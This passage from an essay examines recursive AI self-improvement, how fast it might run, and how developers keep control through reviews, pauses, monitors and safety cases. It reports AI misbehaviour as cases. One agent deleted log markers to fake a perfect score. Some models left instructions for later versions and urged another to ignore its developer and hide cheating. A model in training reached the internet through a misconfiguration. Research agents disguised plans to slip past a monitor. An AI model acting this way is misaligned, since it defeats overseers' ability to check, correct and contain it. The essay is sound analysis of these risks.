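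AlphaZero improved through data alone, because its network design and learning procedure stayed the same throughout. It had no way to find out whether a different network would have learned faster. By contrast, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this claim is missing from the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the models. If the claim is correct, one model helped change the process that produced another.

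A model that trains on its own output follows a training method that people wrote, and it gets better at whatever its output is rewarded for. A model that designs its successor can also improve the training method, so the successor may learn faster, but people may not know what the new method involves.

### A program that edits itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for almost any useful software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each change instead of proving it:

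1. The program starts an archive with one coding agent, which is a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a new feature.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
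5. The child attempts a set of coding tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The program then returns to the second step. Mediocre agents stay in the archive because their descendants sometimes outperform the current best agent's descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and the ability to compare several attempts at a fix.

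This is self-modification, but of a limited kind. The language model inside the agent was frozen, so only the software around it improved. People wrote the rule for choosing parents and picked the tasks, and the agents could change neither.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar evolutionary search to improve algorithms rather than itself. But it runs on DeepMind's Gemini models, and one of its discoveries sped up code used to train Gemini, cutting total training time by 1%. Whether self-improvement matters depends mostly on whether such gains grow or shrink as the process continues.

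### Good's argument and Chalmers's repair

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that they would get bigger. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the argument and supplies the fourth step, which Good left implicit:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
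3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step leaves out resources. People needed decades of experiments and a great deal of money to build the first machine, and a better designer might still be unable to improve on it quickly. The last step has a more serious gap, because the improvements could shrink with each generation. If the first successor is better by one unit, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none ever gets two units ahead of the original machine.

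The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a machine at human level AI, one beyond that level AI+, and a superintelligence AI++. An AI++ would be at least as far above the most intelligent person as people are above mice. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

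Chalmers supports the step to AI+ by assuming that people will build AI by a method they can keep improving. Not every method allows this. Having children produces human-level intelligence, for example, but parents can't adjust the process to get steadily more intelligent children. For the step to AI++, he relies on a proportionality thesis, under which a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine that is 10% more intelligent than the last can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound and the shrinking sequence above cannot occur.

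The intelligence explosion argument depends mainly on the proportionality thesis, which does not follow from the concept of intelligence. The thesis is an empirical claim about how hard the next improvement is for a designer who has just become better. Chalmers could not measure this difficulty in 2010, but economists have since tried to.

### Whether self-improvement can start below human level

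Good's argument starts from a machine far more intelligent than people, and Chalmers's starts from one at human level. On a strict reading, both describe what happens after human-level machine intelligence rather than a route to it.

A machine can be useful in AI research without matching people at most cognitive tasks. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that self-improvement could start in a system that is much better at writing code than at other tasks. Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. A system that is good at programming but weak at other tasks might therefore help to build one that is competent at both.

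Turchin also argues that a machine could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. He counts about 30 places where a system could improve, from faster chips to better learning, and thinks the gains would multiply even though each runs into diminishing returns. If each of the 30 improved performance by 10%, the total gain would be about seventeenfold. This assumes the gains are independent, which is doubtful, because a faster chip doesn't help much if the program is waiting for data. Still, he is right that small one-off gains can combine into a large one without an intelligence explosion.

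### A model of growth

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, on a fixed stock of chips. Let S be the efficiency of their software. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let C be the total research effort so far (not computing power, as in the scaling law). A common model relates them by

S = C^r

The exponent r measures how much efficiency improves as total research effort grows. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. A lower r means improvements get harder to find more quickly.

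Because the researchers are themselves software, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to supply it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Progress speeds up if r is 1.2, because each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and slows down if r is 0.8, because each takes 1.19 times as long. A thousandfold gain in efficiency requires about ten doublings. Together, these take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling when r is 1.2 and nearly 25 times as long when r is 0.8.

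Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The argument requires r to stay above 1 while software improves a great deal. In the simple model, doublings come ten times faster only after S has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r−1)), which is about 130 if r is 1.9 but a million if r is 1.2. Nobody knows whether software can still improve a millionfold, or whether r would hold steady along the way. The estimates of r rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. The evidence favours a value above 1, but not strongly enough to rely on.

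### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a value too low for an explosion. One is that good ideas get harder to find. His main evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has also fallen in farming and drug development.

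Research does have diminishing returns, but an intelligence explosion could happen despite them. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the four decades that Bloom's team studied, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the growth model, this corresponds to an r of about 5. Better chips did not multiply the number of human researchers. If they had, the returns in Thorstad's own example would have been more than enough for accelerating growth. Genewein and colleagues point out that training 18 times as many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by reassigning chips from other work.

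Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities that produce it. Chess programs gain a roughly constant amount of playing strength each time their computing power doubles, so exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady growth in skill. The scaling law implies something similar for model training. In the growth model, S measures the number of researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

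He adds that the model is something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would be more productive. That is fair, but it doesn't restore Good's conclusion, since a million competent researchers are not the same as one mind far more intelligent than any of them. The difference may matter less for control than it seems. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of people, who would struggle to check the work of millions of researchers even if none of those researchers was a genius.

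### Chips, time and tests

The model assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If the number of chips is fixed, they may instead spend their time waiting for experiments to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

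Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises useful effort by only 40%, because they share the same machines. Effort then grows with the square root of S instead of with S itself, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

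Whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends a lot on how informative small experiments are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it can't if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, the shortage of chips matters much less. They already do this to some extent, for example with scaling laws.

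Fixed computing power could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If future improvements follow this pattern, a new algorithm might be of little use until somebody builds a bigger data centre. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies were paying for ever larger runs. With hardware fixed, AI researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that help smaller runs.

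The time each round of improvement takes is a separate limit on growth. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and so halve the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the times for all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, the total time is infinite, no matter how much each round achieves.

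Training runs can take three months or more, so this minimum is not close to zero. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast under this limit. If every round took three months and made systems ten times more capable, they would be ten thousand times more capable after a year. Companies can also improve a model between big training runs with more post-training, though nobody knows how much improvement that can bring.

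Self-improvement also requires testing whether each new version is better than the last. Turchin gives the example of a chess program with a 1% advantage over its predecessor, winning about 5,050 games out of 10,000. He says that confirming this advantage takes more than 10,000 games. It takes many more, because if there are no draws, a program no better than its predecessor would still win at least 5,050 of 10,000 games about one time in six.

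Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or go wrong because nobody has a fast, reliable test of general ability, especially above the human level. In chess, by contrast, a program can be judged by whether it wins. Without a reliable test, a self-improving system might keep raising its scores on a bad one. The lack of a good test seems the most plausible bottleneck outside coding and mathematics, and more chips wouldn't remove it.

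### How much of the research AI does now

Chan and colleagues report two measures from Anthropic. The first is the share of the company's approved code that AI systems write, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, though, and people may have decided what nearly all of that code should do. The second is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work autonomously with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% or less early in 2026 to 26% in August.

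The index is the better measure because it measures who does the whole piece of work, not who types it. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that AI leads does not measure the speed of progress. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is roughly what one would expect. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would get only 35% more done. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger.

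Staff generally report bigger gains than this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and one by the evaluator METR in which technical workers reported a factor of 1.4 to 2. Such self-reports are unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

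Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would grade a conference submission.

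Reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews, and none recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

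Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result may no longer reflect what the best systems can do.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. However, acceptance by reviewers is a noisy signal. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is stronger evidence: in April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice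 than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. So models may already be good at choosing a next step but still poor at noticing, after four days, that the whole project is a dead end.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 15 points. They assume an r of 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if those 15 points make research about ten times more productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

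To estimate how much each point actually adds to researchers' productivity, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet added nothing and staff are now right about the fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. Because the fourfold figure is probably too high, they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

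I would put this less firmly.

The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on r. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the requirement falls to about 8% a point, which the generous figure of 9% would meet. If productivity only doubled, each point was worth about 4%, which is too little for either value of r. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, which would mean that an average since February 2025 understates it for the latest models.

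Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps most with the parts of research where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster. If code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at best double that speed. The slower parts of the research then limit overall progress, and the acceleration ends before it becomes an explosion.

An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to advance rapidly in software and mathematics than in everything at once. A system could then become superhuman at improving algorithms and still do worse than an ordinary person at many other tasks. It might discover a way to learn efficiently from experience, which would help with all of those tasks, but the growth model does not guarantee that such a method exists or that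 this research would find it.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that anything unusual is happening. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He made a more general argument in 2014, using the chipmaker Intel as his example. Thousands of clever engineers there, together more capable than any one person, used each generation of computers to design the next, and this feedback loop produced steady growth.

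The reply to the Intel argument is that better chips gave engineers better tools but did not produce more engineers. Chan and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier technologies because it can take over a growing share of the research itself, so that each improvement speeds up more of the next round. The flat results are good evidence against an explosion now, which hardly any of these researchers claim is happening. They are much weaker evidence about 2028, since a loop slightly below the threshold and one that will never reach it would look much the same today. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how much each new model adds to research productivity and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, but most of that information is inside the companies.

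## Who keeps control when AI improves AI

OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. The company's reason, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, is that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it.

Self-improvement could weaken control in other ways besides speed. A system's aims could change from one generation to the next, the process could optimise a faulty score, and the company that runs it could pull far ahead of everyone else. These problems are largely separate. Aims could drift even if progress were slow, and a perfectly aligned system could still give its owner too much power.

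### Whether successors keep the same aims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any agent with goals has a reason to protect them from change. He imagined altering an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would try to prevent this change, which would be a disaster by its present standards. Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent that wants to preserve books also has a reason to build a successor that wants to preserve them.

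This is good news only if the first system had the right aims. A system with slightly wrong aims would have just as much reason to pass them on, and a reason to resist anyone who tried to fix them. The argument also assumes an agent with stable goals. Today's models may have something looser, such as habits that vary with the prompt, and could pass these on by accident in the training data they write.

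An agent might also try to preserve its goals and fail. It can't predict exactly what a cleverer successor will do, because if it could, it could make the same choices itself. It needs a general reason to trust the successor, and the strongest would be a proof about the successor's code. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this approach that applies even to idealised agents. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent proof system that covers arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons by the same rules, let alone by stronger ones.

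Companies rely on tests instead of proofs, and tests sometimes miss things. Suppose each generation keeps the intended aims with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that no later generation can recover aims once they are lost. The probability that the aims survive fifty generations is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

A method that almost always preserves an AI's aims from one generation to the next would still fail nearly two times in five over the whole chain. The result depends heavily on the probability that the aims survive each generation, which nobody has measured. If that probability is 0.999, the aims survive the whole chain with probability 0.95, but if it is 0.9, they survive with probability 0.005.

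Correcting failures makes the aims much more likely to survive. If people test each generation before it builds the next, and catch and fix nine failures in ten, the chance of keeping the aims rises from 0.99 to 0.999 per generation, which gives 0.95 over fifty generations. Late repairs also help. Suppose nobody catches a failure at once, but each misaligned generation has a 0.2 chance of producing an aligned successor because people notice the problem and fix it. The probability that the current generation is aligned then settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.95, however long the chain gets.

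However, the chance of repairing a fault may depend on how well aligned the current model is. A misaligned model that helps test its successor might approve one with the same fault. If at some point in the chain people can no longer repair such faults, the decline starts again from there.

Correlated errors can make the result better or worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the training method corrupts every generation, and otherwise none is corrupted. The chance that all fifty generations keep the aims is then 99%, the same as for any one of them. Shared errors are much more harmful among the reviewers. Two reviewers who each miss a tenth of failures will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they have the same blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data and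 training may make more correlated mistakes than people do. Ten copies of one model may therefore catch few more failures than a single copy would.

There is some evidence that models try to influence other models. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (The Standard, 2026) summarises six reports of misbehaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026. Some models had inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In another case, an unreleased model told an agent in training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating, adding, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI cautions that these are individual instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. But they suggest that an unwanted aim could reach a later model through text it reads.

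### Optimising a flawed score

A strong search will exploit flaws in the score used to choose which changes to keep, even if nothing in the system intends to cheat. Suppose one candidate change in a thousand exploits a flaw and gets a perfect score that no legitimate change can match. A search that tries ten candidates will select an exploit about 1% of the time. One that tries a thousand will do so 63% of the time, and one that tries five thousand, more than 99% of the time. A test that was good enough for a small research team may therefore be useless for a large automated one.

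In one experiment, developers used the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that edits its own code, to reduce a fault in which agents claimed to have run tools they had not run. Their scoring program checked the agents' logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

Human judgment can also serve as the score, but it is flawed too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers reject every error they notice, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that are hard to see. The paper adds that AI systems may make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.

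The obvious defence is a hidden test that the system never optimises for. It works at first, but each time developers use it to choose between two versions of the system, they optimise for it a little. The test gradually becomes less reliable, so they keep needing new ones. Someone also has to know what to test for, which is harder when the system has abilities that no earlier one had.

### Review at the speed of the machine

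Suppose an AI system makes 100 changes a week to its successor's training, and people can check all of them. If the number of changes doubles five times while the staff stays the same, they can check only 100 of 3,200, or about 3%. A random sample of that size will still usually reveal common faults. If one change in fifty has a certain fault, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one example. But it has a 97% chance of missing a single disastrous change, so sampling protects reasonably well against sloppy work but poorly against sabotage, which may need only one change.

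Other AI systems could check the remaining changes, although the reviewers might share the researcher's blind spots.

A company could require human approval for each new generation of AI before work continues, but the faster research moves, the more progress each review delays. A two-week review now delays two weeks of progress. If AI made research ten times faster, the company would lose as much progress during the same review as it makes in 20 weeks today. Companies would therefore be most tempted to skip reviews when research was fastest, which is also when they would most need them.

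Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to make this kind of growth level off in an S-shaped curve, long before it approaches infinity, but they say nobody knows when those frictions will begin. Levelling off would not help much if reviewers had already fallen behind during the steep part of the curve, because people would be using systems that nobody had properly checked.

### The developer's growing lead

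Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months behind. If the efficiency of their software doubles every six months, the leader's software is always twice as efficient as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lag spans six doublings, so the leader's software is 2^6 = 64 times as efficient.

The leading developer could also keep its best model for its own research, leaving everyone else to see only older ones. Staff who can refuse orders are a check on power within a company as well as a state, and automation would weaken that check. A laboratory run mostly by AI might need only a few dozen people, chosen by its management.

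InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. It does as long as rivals stay close to the leader. Ideas leak, staff change jobs, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader, so rivals could catch up. But they may not do so fast enough to offset a lead that grows because better AI speeds up AI research. Competition also puts companies that wait at a disadvantage, and OpenAI acknowledges this when it says that common standards would protect careful companies from falling behind competitors.

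A lead in AI development can help safety if the leader uses it to be more cautious. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead in September 2026, should hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being careful. That is a reasonable use of a lead, but the leader alone decides whether to use it that way.

### Whether people can watch and pause the work

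Self-improvement needs chips, electricity and laboratories, which people can monitor and shut down. OpenAI has already paused work several times. In August 2026 it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

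This is good evidence that a company can stop its own systems at present. But being able to stop a system quickly is useful only if somebody knows when to do it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments so that staff can find the gaps. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, still reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

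Governments can easily find a large data centre, because it is enormous and uses as much electricity as a city, but they would have more trouble working out what it is doing. Chips running AI systems that do research use electricity in much the same way as chips answering customers' questions. Monitoring hardware from outside could therefore reveal self-improvement that requires new factories and data centres, but it could easily miss improvement in software alone, which is probably faster. Inspectors would need access to the company's records and staff to detect software improvement.

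### Using AI for alignment research

If AI can speed up all research, it can speed up alignment research too. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten known alignment failures, such as deception, flattering the user's opinions and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

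Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how it performed, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

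The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.4 and training raises it to 0.91, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall.

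The agents found a working method for each of the ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. However, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject a drop of that size.

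Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

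This does not show that the agents are better alignment researchers. The people submitted an idea but could not see how it performed or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine what it finds. That seems fair. A good researcher might also have done much better with 150 tries, but they would have taken her weeks.

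The monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating the model could not recognise.

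In a smaller experiment that bears directly on inherited aims, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version of the model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus, which had Anthropic's full training. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for faults that an audit can measure. But the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the more general problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and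 the agents again outperformed human researchers.

All of this depends on having a good score. Chen and colleagues warn that new kinds of misalignment will have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. If automation made capability research ten times faster and alignment research only three times faster, the gap would widen even though both had sped up.

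*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests a partial solution. Automated researchers could start with experiments, including some on how to evaluate AI research and how to detect scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. Better evaluation would then make it safer to give them harder problems. This order makes sense as long as people can check the early results without relying on the systems being tested.

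### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which require the developer to argue that a system is safe rather than leaving critics to prove that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying AI systems to developing them. This matters for self-improvement because a model can do a lot of damage, or a lot of research, before its release.

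On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because training could then teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it.

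Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* mentions the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Companies would also need to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example as a grader or a source of training data, so that they could undo its effects. This would remedy inherited faults only if the company found the misalignment.

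Most of these are good rules, but thezvi doubts that following them all would give a company a good argument that a sufficiently advanced system is safe. He also wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if safeguards block it, and he would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. The managers on OpenAI's list all work for the company that wants to finish the run, so the proposal does little to limit the developer's power over everyone else.

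By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Apollo Research, one of the four outside groups that now assess its models, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that hard tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors would have missed the attempts. The fourth is also the most doubtful, since Astra already reveals less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

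Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They favour measuring ability with a combination of other evaluations and perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average error in predicting text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning seems to account for much of the progress since 2024, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could let through a model far more capable than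 people would expect from its score.

A rule about training runs also does not cover systems that improve without training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself without retraining its language model, so OpenAI's September guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, would not have required a safety case for any of its rounds of self-improvement.

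## Copying the human brain

A whole brain emulation is software that would get its abilities from a scan of a person's brain instead of from a training run. A good enough copy of a typical person could do whatever that person can, so it would reach human level even if nobody had worked out what intelligence is.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) produced the first full plan, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Their central hypothesis is that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they have a database of its low-level details and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Someone who knows no Hungarian can likewise copy out a Hungarian novel, provided they know which marks on the page are letters. Nobody is yet sure which details of the brain an emulation has to include.

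### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that makes it do so. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Software that gives the same output as the brain for each input is a simulation. To be an emulation, it must also update its internal state by the same rule as the brain, although it may store that state in a different form.

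*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory they never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would remember the event or tell you that it didn't.

A copy cannot match the original brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy would then do something the person might have done.

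Neuromorphic AI uses principles from the brain but does not copy a particular person's brain. An engineer might build chips that communicate in spikes, as neurons do, or imitate the way the cortex learns. Such a system would not have a person's memories or values, and its aims would come from training, with all the problems that brings. Bostrom warned in 2014 that research on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first, since a partial understanding of the brain may be enough for a new learning algorithm but not for a copy of a person. A project meant to give machines human aims could therefore produce a machine that learns like a human but lacks those aims.

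### What a wiring diagram leaves out

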